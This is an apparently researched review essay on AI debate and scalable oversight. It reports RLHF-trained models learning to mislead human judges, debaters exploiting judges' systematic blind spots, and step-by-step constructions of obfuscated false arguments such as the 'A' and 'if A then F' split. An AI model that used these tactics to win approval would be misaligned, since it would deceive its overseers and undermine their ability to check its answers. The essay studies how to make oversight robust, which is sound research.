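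After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. On the reading task, the trained models invented or selected evidence more convincingly and contradicted themselves less. Carelessness doesn't explain people's errors, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after the models were trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

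Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these experiments in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems with the training. The reward model had no access to the story, so it could not distinguish a true answer from a plausible one. The model in training received only the first few hundred words, and in about 86% to 88% of cases these did not include the information needed to answer. In their reproduction of the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

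They then repeated the version with general preferences using a newer model, the full story and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near 50%. They did not repeat the human study or the version trained on verdicts about similar arguments. For code, they found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the code result.

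Chandna and colleagues' own results do not support their claim that the misleading behaviour on the reading task was due entirely to the missing text. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model learned so little, but something else, perhaps the older model, must have contributed to the original misleading behaviour.

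Wen's team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argued that cutting long texts is common when computing power is limited, and that hiding the story simulates supervisors who lack the time to check it. They cited hidden-passage debates as precedent, but the judges in those debates could at least rely on verified quotations, which this reward model did not have.

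The finding that people accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers still stands, but the critique undermines the claim that ordinary training on human approval caused this, because the reading model had almost no way to earn rewards by being right. The set-up probably explains why that model became misleading, and the judges' weakness explains why it succeeded. The set-up would be a strange way to train a reading model, but scalable oversight is meant for tasks where the rater really cannot check the answer.

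### Why better models could make this worse

Elasky and colleagues compare such training to paying an expert according to how good the answer looks to a non-expert. This gives the expert a reason to be persuasive, and a more capable expert will be better at persuading.

In an invented example, a model that writes one random argument for a wrong answer fools the judge 2% of the time. If it writes 50 independent arguments and can tell which ones would work on her, it has at least one that works 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The increase comes from the model's better search, since the judge is no worse than before. An error rate measured on typical arguments can therefore greatly understate how often a trained model would fool the judge.

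Developers might not notice a judge getting worse during training. Kenton and colleagues could see it happen in training on mathematics because they had the correct answers. A developer without those answers would see only rising rewards and would not know when to stop training.

The main reply is that in debate a stronger opponent is also better at searching, and can look for the flaw in each of those arguments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that AI judges became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment supports the reply under actual training, though only with limits on the critic's length. They think "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training without such limits. Longer arguments also had the largest estimated effect on people in Liu's study, so limiting length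 is a sensible precaution with human judges too.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* suggests a more modest role for the opponent. It updates the 2018 game in which debaters reveal parts of a picture, and varies how hard the AI agents search for winning moves. With a judge that did not learn, consultancy became less accurate as the agents grew more capable, while debate's accuracy held steady. But debate was barely more accurate than combining the judge's guesses from random parts of the picture. With judges trained for the game, debate and consultancy were about equally effective. The opponent seems to have kept the agents from exploiting the judge, but to have given the judge little new information.

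### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) assumes that people will keep making systematic errors and asks whether the rules of debate could tolerate them. UK AISI, where he works, lists limited attention, prior beliefs and moral blind spots among the sources of such errors.

He imagines a long argument that comes down to many small questions for a human judge. The judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, which describes how often each question comes up. Nobody knows which questions the judge gets wrong.

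Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Irving also lets Bob pick a set of questions and replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes whenever the debate reaches one of them. The set may cover at most a fraction ε of the questions, measured by μ.

If Alice's claim is false and she would win only because the judge makes mistakes, Bob can correct all of them, since they affect at most a fraction ε of the questions, and Alice loses. If her claim is true, Bob can use the same power to replace correct answers with wrong ones. Alice then needs an argument that holds whichever answers he changes, for example because several separate lines of reasoning lead to the same conclusion. If both play perfectly, she wins exactly when such an argument exists.

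A real Bob would not know where all the judge's mistakes are, and Irving is unsure how much of the result holds for debaters with limited ability. Bob also could not write out his whole set of questions, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of him before the debate and asking the copy about each question separately, with no memory of the others. Developers could test the copy on questions drawn from μ to check that it doesn't overrule too many. But the copy would have to work out much of its strategy in advance, which Irving admits could be very hard.

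### When every question falls in the bad 1%

Suppose ε is 1% and people ordinarily face 10,000 questions, all equally common. The judge then gets 100 of them wrong. Suppose also that a debate depends on 50 questions. If these were typical, the judge would make about one mistake in every two debates.

After training, however, the debaters may have learned to steer every debate to the 100 bad questions. The judge would then get all 50 answers wrong, even though she still errs on only 1% of ordinary questions. Irving concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions does not make debate safe.

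Bob's power to overrule 1% of answers does not easily solve this, because its effect depends on which questions the 1% is measured against. If it is 1% of ordinary questions, he can overrule all 100 bad ones and defeat a false claim. But the 50 questions in a debate are only 0.5% of the total, so he could also overrule every answer in an honest debate, and Alice could never prove anything. If it is 1% of the questions that trained debaters actually ask, he can overrule about one answer in every two debates, and nearly all the mistakes stand.

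Wei Dai raised the first of these problems in a comment on the post, using an example from computing. Suppose the judge could always tell whether a computer program would eventually stop. Only a tiny fraction of the judge's answers about programs are relevant to any one program, so if Bob knows which program is under debate, he could overrule all the relevant ones. Irving's reply does not address this example.

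Developers can collect the questions that trained debaters ask and test people on them, as long as someone can establish the right answers. They would have to repeat the test as training continued, because the debaters might move on to other questions. In Liu's results, people's answers changed with the wording, so each wording would have to count as a separate question. That gives debaters far more places to look for human mistakes. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that human error depends on whether the judge is tired, rushed or being manipulated, and that Irving's theory needs a richer account of it.

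Wei Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε. Experiments can't verify it for questions with no known answers, which are the ones where people most need oversight. Irving replied that in some cases a larger or more expert team with more time can give better answers. Comparing these with the ordinary judge's answers would give some idea of ε if developers also knew μ, which he thinks is hard to determine. He said developers could instead raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress on its task and then lower it a little, though he said this option "isn't amazing".

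Comparing the judge with better judges is useful but would miss any mistake that the experts share. The alternative is to find the largest error rate ε at which the system still does useful work, but the judge's real error rate may be higher. Wei Dai's objection therefore still holds for the hardest questions, though a debate that tolerates some errors is better than one that assumes none.

### Juries and shared mistakes

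In his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris, another AISI researcher, makes a similar argument about debaters steering towards a judge's blind spots. As a partial remedy, he suggests replacing the single judge with a jury of people, which helps when the jurors' mistakes are relatively uncorrelated but can make matters worse when they share a bias. Liu and colleagues also cite a later paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), on the benefits and weaknesses of juries.

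Suppose 11 jurors vote independently and decide by majority. Each would be equally likely to choose either side of a debate, but one side's wording attracts them as strongly as the average alteration in Liu's study. Each juror then chooses that side 58.6% of the time, and the jury chooses it 72% of the time, so voting increases the shift from 8.6 percentage points to 22.

Carro and colleagues found that counting jurors' votes gave slightly better verdicts than relying on individual jurors, but their debaters had not trained against a jury. Debaters trained that way would be rewarded only for winning over a majority, so they would look for mistakes that most jurors share. Choosing jurors with different backgrounds might reduce the number of shared mistakes, but adding more jurors of the same kind would not.

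## Arguments too long for any judge to check

A jury, like a single judge, can decide only on what the debaters present. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described debates in which readers could not tell a false argument from a true one. Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues had been running debates about physics between people, and changed the rules each time a dishonest debater found a way to cheat. One way of cheating survived every change, and they attributed this to the debate method rather than to the judges. Later theoretical work changed the rules again so that these false arguments should no longer win, but the new rules also excluded some true arguments.

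### Physics puzzles and changing rules

The team, then at OpenAI, used short puzzles that confuse most people but that an expert can answer confidently. In one, the solver has to say what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One expert argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

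Some early failures were the judges' fault. Crowdworkers gave poor verdicts, partly because they were inattentive, so the researchers introduced a screening test to select careful non-experts. It admitted people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. Debates in free prose still went wrong, even when able, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

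Other failures came from the set-up, because some puzzles could reasonably be read in more than one way. The researchers let debaters put questions about the wording to a "question-definer", who did not see the debate. The remaining changes were to the rules of debate.

| What the dishonest debater could do | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodge questions and steer away from weak points | Each side lists its claims, the other side objects, and the next round deals with one disputed claim |
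| Make true claims that together suggest something false | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Use a word in two senses | Cross-examination |
| Raise the same question repeatedly so that the debate never ends | Choosing the next claim costs the debater a little of their score |
| Claim 99.99% certainty when 98% is right | A scoring rule that punishes overconfidence |

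The last problem arises because, if a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% will look better than one who says 98% whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, the exaggerator scores about 0.02 higher when the claim is true and 5.3 lower when it is false, so exaggerating loses about 0.09 on average.

Cross-examination takes an example to explain. Suppose a dishonest debater says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). He says three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If his opponent disputes the first count, he lists 2, 3 and 5. If she disputes the second, he lists 5 and 7. He gets away with this because he counts 5 in whichever half she disputes.

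Experimenters can save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what "between" meant, and the copy won't know which half is in dispute. If it includes 5 in both halves, the opponent can point out that the halves overlap. If it includes 5 in only one half, the count for the other half is false. If copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. The researchers couldn't copy a person, so they devised substitutes, such as asking a teammate who has read the debate only up to that statement.

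In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. A judge who understands each step could rely on an argument that nobody could read in full. But this result, like the 2018 theorem, assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find a false step.

### One false step in a hundred

Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because she has a separate proof of the right answer. But she can say only that any particular step has a 1% chance of being false.

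The judge has time to check five steps, and there is a 95% chance that all five are true. If they are, she has a long argument that has passed every check she made, and an opponent who insists that it contains a mistake but can't say where.

Now suppose the argument is sound and the opponent is lying. He can make the same complaint, and the judge's five checks will again find nothing wrong. If she began with even odds that the argument was sound, those checks should raise her confidence only to about 51%. She would have to check 90 of the 100 steps and find no error to reach 91%.

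Such arguments are easy to build. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that he thinks is as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false. If A is false, the first assertion is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its "if" part is false. Exactly one of the two is false either way, and he doesn't need to know which. He can defend each of them the same way, which gives four statements with one false among them, and after seven rounds he has 128 statements.

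Barnes and Christiano give an example using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A liar denying that it has any prime factors picks a number X and claims that there are none below X and none above it. The opponent would have to know where a factor lies to say which claim is wrong.

They didn't expect this particular trick to defeat debate, because the honest side could explain that factors are hard to find, so the opponent's failure to find one shouldn't impress anyone. They saw no such giveaway in the physics puzzles. As far as they could tell, for every puzzle they had been studying, someone could build a dishonest argument that looked like an honest one.

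The honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two that Barnes and Christiano published had about 30 statements each, with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' largest disagreement over a single statement was about 100% versus 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of one statement, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

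### Why the method got the blame

In the 100-step example, the judge is right about every step she checks, so an expert would do no better on those steps. An expert might know the answer without the debate, but then the debate would be unnecessary.

Doubling the judge's time lets her check only twice as many steps, and the liar can cancel that gain with one more round of splitting, which doubles the number of steps. Stronger debaters may not help either. A stronger honest debater will find some flaws that a weaker one would miss, but the liar is stronger too and can choose statements that are hard for both of them.

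The honest debater's knowledge may also do little to help her find the flaw. An expert often trusts an answer because of concepts and instincts built up over many similar problems. To persuade a layperson, she has to replace these with a much longer chain of simple steps, and her instincts may not tell her which step in someone else's chain is false. One reader suggested that she could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument was suspicious. The reply was that her only reason for suspicion might be that this approach to a physics problem feels messy, which is hard to defend in a debate.

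Barnes and Christiano called their original hope for debate "overly optimistic". They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw. Random checks can do this if the argument is short, or if it is robust, meaning that many steps would have to be false before the conclusion failed. Suppose the conclusion of a 100-step argument fails only when at least 20 steps are false. Ten random checks would then find a false step at least 90% of the time, compared with 10% if only one step were false. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither short enough nor robust enough.

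Barnes and Christiano support their case mainly with reasoning and examples, and they report no accuracy figures. The people who built the arguments were helping to look for weaknesses in the rules. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that this had not been done systematically. A physicist new to the arguments might have found some of them. Barnes and Christiano also say that the tactic was less obviously useful in free-form debates, where a liar has easier tricks.

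These gaps make it unclear how often the problem arises, but they don't weaken the diagnosis much. If neither debater can find the flaw, the judge reads nearly the same transcript whether the argument is true or false, so reading it more carefully cannot help. This differs from the case of the inattentive crowdworkers, where screening did help.

### Writing out the whole argument

Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge can understand, and then quote from each other's. The honest debater could then read the other's whole argument and find the unsupported step. Barnes and Christiano's side agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out.

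Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, developed a theory for this kind of debate. They model human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The debaters can predict many of its answers from what they have learned about people. The judge has to ask actual people, so the aim is for the judge to need few questions.

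"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that the honest debater can win without doing much more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. The method is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The results also cover judges whose answers vary at random. With such a judge, the honest debater wins more often than not, and taking the majority outcome of repeated debates makes the result more reliable.

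Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts a long legal contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, but having an expert read every draft during training would be far too expensive. Under their rules, a person would read only a small, fixed number of sentences, because the opposing model would have searched the rest for mistakes.

In the 100-step example, every step would have to be in a form that careful people could judge. The honest debater could then test all 100 steps and show the judge the false one. The liar in the RSA-2048 debate could no longer just assert that there are no factors below X. He would have to write out the checks that support this claim, and there are far too many to write out.

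Honest debaters have to meet the same requirement. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, explains that a model may have a short argument that another AI can follow, but the version people can judge is too long for any model to produce. For example, a programmer who knows from experience that some code is sound would have to document how and why every piece works. Doubly-efficient debate therefore avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up the very long arguments that made debate attractive.

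### Letting the honest debater be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the long arguments in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Under their rules, the honest debater only has to say how likely each step is to be true, rather than pick out the false step as the earlier rules required.

Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She splits that subclaim, and they continue until they reach one that a person can judge directly. Alice earns points for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors and loses points when she is wrong.

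In a single round with the 100-step argument, Bob can keep Alice from gaining by obfuscation without finding the flaw himself. He says that each step is 99% likely to be true, but that one of them must be false, so the conclusion fails. Alice has to claim that one of his figures is wrong. Suppose she picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the step is true, she gains 0.01, and if it is the false one, she loses 0.99. Since she doesn't know where the false step is, her expected gain of 0.99 × 0.01 equals her expected loss of 0.01 × 0.99, and she gains nothing on average.

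A dishonest Bob could try the same thing against a sound argument. He gives each of 100 true steps a 99% probability and again insists that one must be false. Alice knows the steps are true, so she is certain to gain 0.01, but that is a tiny penalty for Bob, who is completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol makes later rounds worth more than earlier ones so that it penalizes his small errors enough. The increase needed depends on how fragile the argument is.

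Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure an argument's fragility with a number ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be true, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to change.

The paper contrasts this with a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. Bob would have to give each supporting study a 25% chance of being wrong before he could reject the conclusion outright. An honest Alice can easily show that doubts this large are mistaken.

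The theorem has two halves:

- **An honest Alice can win** against any Bob if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable enough.
- **A dishonest Alice can't profit much**, because some Bob can hold down her reward with computing power not much greater than hers. This holds even if her argument is unstable and full of questions that neither of them can answer.

If a true argument is fragile, Bob can defeat it. The protocol is designed to reject some true arguments rather than accept false ones. Barnes and Christiano had looked for a way to tell true fragile arguments from false ones, and prover–estimator debate doesn't provide it. The protocol's usefulness therefore depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has established. Mathematical proofs are usually fragile, since one false step ruins them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving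 these to proof-checking software and using debate where a conclusion rests on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

Stability also affects how many debates training needs. With ten subclaims in each of three rounds, choosing subclaims at random would take about 1,000 debates to find a single flaw. If ρ is 4, about 4³, or 64, debates could provide a useful signal, ignoring constant factors.

The second half of the theorem shows that a good Bob exists, but not that training will find him. The proof constructs him with a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires the correct answers. The computation he needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims Alice offers at once, so a real debate would have to split 100 steps over several rounds. The guarantee covers average rewards, not the verdict in every debate, and the researchers leave systematic errors in human judgement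 for later work.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they joined the July 2026 version as co-authors.

### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of a debate the judge has to look at. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits she can read from the question and the transcript and still be sure of the right verdict.

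Suppose the answer to a question is the output of a circuit made of simple logic gates, each of which combines two bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts the result or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which gate he named, its two inputs and its output, and checks whether the output is correct. For a circuit with s gates, she reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million gates.

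The same trick works on the judge's reasoning. If the judge would normally need a long calculation to decide who won, Alice can write it out and Bob can point to an error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for any problem that debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

They conclude that a question a million bits long requires about 20 queries "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem". This is slightly optimistic, because 20 is roughly the minimum if the answer depends on every bit of the question, and their formula allows up to 43 for a circuit with a trillion gates. Both numbers are still tiny, and most of the bits the judge queries only tell her where to look for the one check she makes.

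Needing few checks is good news for developers who worry about the cost of human time, but it doesn't help with obfuscated arguments. One check would settle the 100-step example if the honest debater knew which step to name. The 2026 proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who always know which step to name. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list two open problems, which are how to handle debaters with limited power and whether debates between real language models need as few checks as the theory predicts.

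### Evidence from trained models

The clearest examples of obfuscated arguments still come from people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in earlier experiments and that debaters will probably end up using it in some settings. Those experiments were the physics debates, whose participants were deliberately testing the rules. A model trained only to win might discover the same strategy, but those debates don't show that it would.

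Most of the experiments with language models were unlikely to reveal obfuscated arguments. The hidden-passage debates lasted only a few short rounds, and a quotation could settle many of the disputes. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic had 150 words to name an error in a single solution. These studies did not report any obfuscated arguments, but that is weak evidence that trained models won't use them.

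The tangled programs that Wen and colleagues' model wrote after training come closer to this case. But no opponent was looking for errors in them, and a well-chosen test could have exposed those errors, so the experiment doesn't show that an honest debater would have been unable to find them.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe their work as the first full test of prover–estimator debate with trained language models. They used long-context reasoning tasks with verifiable answers, and examined how the incentives can go wrong in practice even when the rewards follow the theory. But incentives can fail without obfuscation. To show obfuscation, an experimenter would have to establish that the honest model could not have found the flaw with the computing power it had, not just that it argued badly.

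## Controls that separate the causes

When debaters miss a flaw, the judge reaches the same wrong verdict whether no honest debater could have found it or a better one would have. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by rerunning the debates with better debaters and the same judge and questions. To find out whether the judge was at fault, they have to keep the debaters and change the judge. An experiment that varies both the debaters and the judge can also show whether better debaters help only when the judge is good enough to follow them.

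### Before changing the judge or the debaters

A faulty set-up is the easiest cause to rule out. Experts with access to all the material should answer the questions first. If they disagree with the answer key on 8% of the questions, even a perfect procedure will seem to fail about that often. Each judge should then answer without help, to give a baseline.

Researchers also need evidence from outside the debate results that their "stronger" judges and debaters are stronger. Otherwise they would be calling a judge good only because debate worked with that judge. To test judges, they could use transcripts in which experts have confirmed that one side made a decisive point, and count how often each judge acts on it. To test debaters, they could ask them to find errors planted in the material.

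In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, picking the most persuasive of four drafts seems to have raised the debaters' ratings without significantly improving the judge's accuracy. Either stronger debaters don't help the judge on those tasks, or persuasiveness is the wrong kind of strength.

### Two judges and two sets of debaters

In an invented experiment, two judges of different ability each read debates between weaker models and debates between stronger ones.

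| | No debate | Weaker debaters | Stronger debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker judge | 55% | 60% | 62% |
| Stronger judge | 64% | 66% | 78% |

Averaged over both sets of debates, the stronger judge scores 72% and the weaker one 61%, a judge effect of 11 points. Averaged over both judges, accuracy is 70% with the stronger debaters and 63% with the weaker ones, a debater effect of 7 points. The stronger debaters raise the weaker judge's accuracy by 2 points and the stronger judge's by 12. The 10-point difference between those gains is the interaction.

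The interaction matters most here, because debate works well in this example only when both the judge and the debaters are good. A team that used only the weaker judge would see a 2-point gain and wrongly conclude that better debaters don't help. A team that used only the weaker debaters would see the stronger judge lead by 6 points, less than her 9-point lead without debate, and wrongly conclude that judging wasn't the problem. Subtracting each judge's unaided score changes the judge effect but leaves the interaction at 10 points, because it lowers both entries in a row by the same amount.

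If stronger debaters raised both judges' scores by the same amount, the weaker debaters were limiting the scores. If the stronger judge gained more than the weaker judge from both sets of debates, the weaker judge was missing something in them. If even the best pairing stayed near 64% and researchers had already checked the set-up, they would have reason to suspect the method, though both the judge and the debaters might still be too weak. Scores near 100% can produce an apparent interaction because the judge has little room to improve.

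Kenton and colleagues came close to this design by having two Gemini judges rate debates among the same five debaters. The two judges gave broadly similar ratings, except that the weaker judge rated Gemma 7B relatively higher as a debater. The results show no sign of a large interaction between judge and debater, but the debates had only opening arguments and both judges came from the same model family.

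### How many verdicts it takes

An experiment's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To compare two groups whose true accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the number of verdicts needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 combines 80% power with the usual 5% significance threshold. Distinguishing 65% from 75% takes about 326 verdicts per group (7.85 × 0.415 / 0.01), but each of the code pilots had ten.

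Detecting an interaction takes more verdicts than detecting a difference between two groups, because an interaction is a difference between two differences and all four groups contribute random error. Detecting a 10-point interaction takes about 650 verdicts in each of the four cells, or 2,600 in total. In a 2014 post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, Simonsohn explains that a study testing whether a second factor removes an effect needs at least twice as many participants per cell as the study that showed the effect. If the cell size stays the same, power falls from 80% to 51%.

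*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) gives a larger number by compatible reasoning. In a balanced experiment, the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of the estimate of a main effect, so an interaction as large as the main effect needs four times the total sample, and one half as large needs 16 times. The required sample also depends on the interaction's shape, as *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains. If better debaters helped one judge by 10 points and harmed the other by 10, the interaction would be 20 points and about 160 verdicts per cell would be enough.

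By the same calculation, Michael and colleagues would have needed roughly 1,400 sessions instead of 413 to reliably detect the 12-point swing in their 2023 study.

Researchers need fewer verdicts if both judges see the same saved debates. For example, if only the stronger judge is right in 20% of debates and only the weaker judge is right in 10%, about 230 debates, each judged by both, would be enough to detect the 10-point difference. Having the same people judge several debates increases the number of verdicts needed. If each person judges ten debates and verdicts from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, researchers need about 45% more.

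AI judges can give thousands of verdicts, but more verdicts on the same questions don't show whether a result holds for other questions. Kenton and colleagues, for example, generated about 5 million model responses from 128 questions per task.

### What to compare a debate with

Crossing judges and debaters doesn't show what debate itself contributes. Neither does a comparison with an unaided judge, because a judge who has read a debate has also read whatever facts and quotations the debaters supplied. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call this the weak baseline problem. It is clearest when experimenters hide a text from the judge, but they argue that it is much more general, because nobody knows how to adjust for the information or intelligence that a procedure gives the judge.

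Consultancy lets the judge hear from the stronger model. Kenton and colleagues assigned the model an answer to defend, right or wrong, to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, considers consultancy too easy to beat because it resembles a one-round debate with one side removed at random. Debate's lead over consultancy may therefore show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time.

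Roger would instead train the adviser to be as convincing as possible and let it choose its side (open consultancy). If the truth is easier to defend, even an adviser that wants to mislead will learn to argue for the truth. In one of Roger's models, an argument's convincingness is partly random. If arguments for the correct answer average 0.1, arguments for the wrong answer average −0.1, and both have a standard deviation of 1, a judge who picks the more convincing side of a debate will be right only 56% of the time. An adviser who can't predict the random part does best by defending the correct answer every time, so open consultancy is always right.

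The model assumes that putting two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is. That removes the main reason for having a debate. A commenter gave the example of two plausible arguments, one that √3 is rational and one that it is irrational. A judge might accept either one alone but would have to choose between them in a debate. Roger replied that interactions between arguments often matter, but that only experiments can show for which tasks.

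Another commenter, who had worked on debate experiments, defended the forced assignment. Deferring to an accurate model scores well even without supervision, the commenter argued, which leaves little room for one supervision method to look better than another. Assigning answers at even odds makes any effect easier to see. In the commenter's view, open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the model also chooses its answer. Roger accepted ordinary consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work, rather than for those seeking the best way to use an untrusted expert.

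Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe an extreme case of deferral, in which the judge believes whatever the model chooses to argue. On a sample of school mathematics questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time. This procedure provides no oversight, yet it would outscore most procedures that use a weak judge.

No single comparison can do all the work, because a lead for debate means something different in each case.

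| Debate does better than | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | The debate supplied something useful, perhaps only facts |
| The judge with the debaters' evidence but no arguments | The arguments helped |
| Consultancy | An opponent limits the harm a dishonest adviser can do |
| Open consultancy | An opponent helps even when the model picks its own side |
| Accepting the model's answer | The judge corrects more errors than she introduces |

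The evidence-only condition is probably the most useful control for finding the cause of a failure. If the judge does as well with quotations alone as with a full debate, either the arguments were poor or she couldn't use them. The crossed design can separate these explanations. Few studies have included an evidence-only condition.

### Measuring whether honesty pays

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose replacing judge accuracy with the agent score difference, or ASD. They run a procedure twice on each question, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Let p_T be the probability the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and p_F the probability she gives the false answer in the second. Then:

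ASD = log p_T − log p_F

If the judge assigns the true answer a probability of 0.8 after an honest argument and the false answer a probability of 0.6 after a dishonest one, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A positive score means that a model rewarded for being believed gets a higher reward for telling the truth. A judge who believes everything assigns both answers a probability of 1, so the ASD is 0 however accurate the model is.

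In their trial, GPT-4o mini judged 100 school mathematics questions. They scored the results with a squared-error version of ASD, which has a maximum of 2 and isn't comparable with the 0.29 above. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone scored 1.24, a single argument with no questions from the judge scored 1.23, and consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37.

The inference that questioning a consultant makes a judge easier to manipulate is uncertain because the models also had different instructions. Consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. Models giving a single argument got the debaters' prompt, with instructions to look for a plausible reading of the question that would make their answer right. This difference could explain some of the gap, and an experiment that gave both the same instructions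 would show how much.

ASD has other limits, most of which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge. It requires known answers and a model that can imitate a dishonest one reasonably well, which the code pilots lacked. It is also an average, so a high score can hide a few questions on which lying is well rewarded.

The logarithmic version also depends on how readily the judge believes anyone. Suppose a more sceptical judge gives the true answer 0.4 after an honest argument and the false answer 0.2 after a dishonest one. Over the two runs, she gives the correct answer an average probability of 60%, the same as the judge in the first example, but her ASD is 0.69 instead of 0.29. The higher score may reflect a real difference in how much the model gains from honesty, but it doesn't mean she is better at recognising the truth.

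### Better judgement or less agreement

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and decisions, separates a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from her general readiness to reject. Let H be the share of wrong answers she rejects and F the share of correct answers she rejects. The function z turns each share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

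d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the judge discriminates better, and a lower c means she rejects more readily. In this invented example, half the answers are wrong.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a critic | 60% | 20% | 70% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| With critic A | 80% | 40% | 70% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
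| With critic B | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |

Both critics raise the share of wrong answers the judge catches from 60% to 80%. Critic A only makes her more suspicious, and she could get the same result without a critic by rejecting more answers, right or wrong. Critic B helps her see which answers are wrong.

The same test clarifies some earlier results. The written arguments in Recchia and colleagues' first study may have worked like critic A, since they made people more sceptical without clearly making them more discerning. The opponent in Kenton and colleagues' open debates looks more like critic B, because judges' d′ was higher in open debate than in open consultancy, where it was near zero.

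Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used this method to study AI overseers in *Beyond Accuracy*. Five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations, each of which was either correct or broke exactly one of the user's requirements. Evidence of the error was always visible. The researchers varied only the account of how an assistant had supposedly reached its recommendation. This ranged from no account to a long list of checks, and the most elaborate version included a false claim that the assistant had verified the broken requirement.

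| Account shown | Accuracy | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
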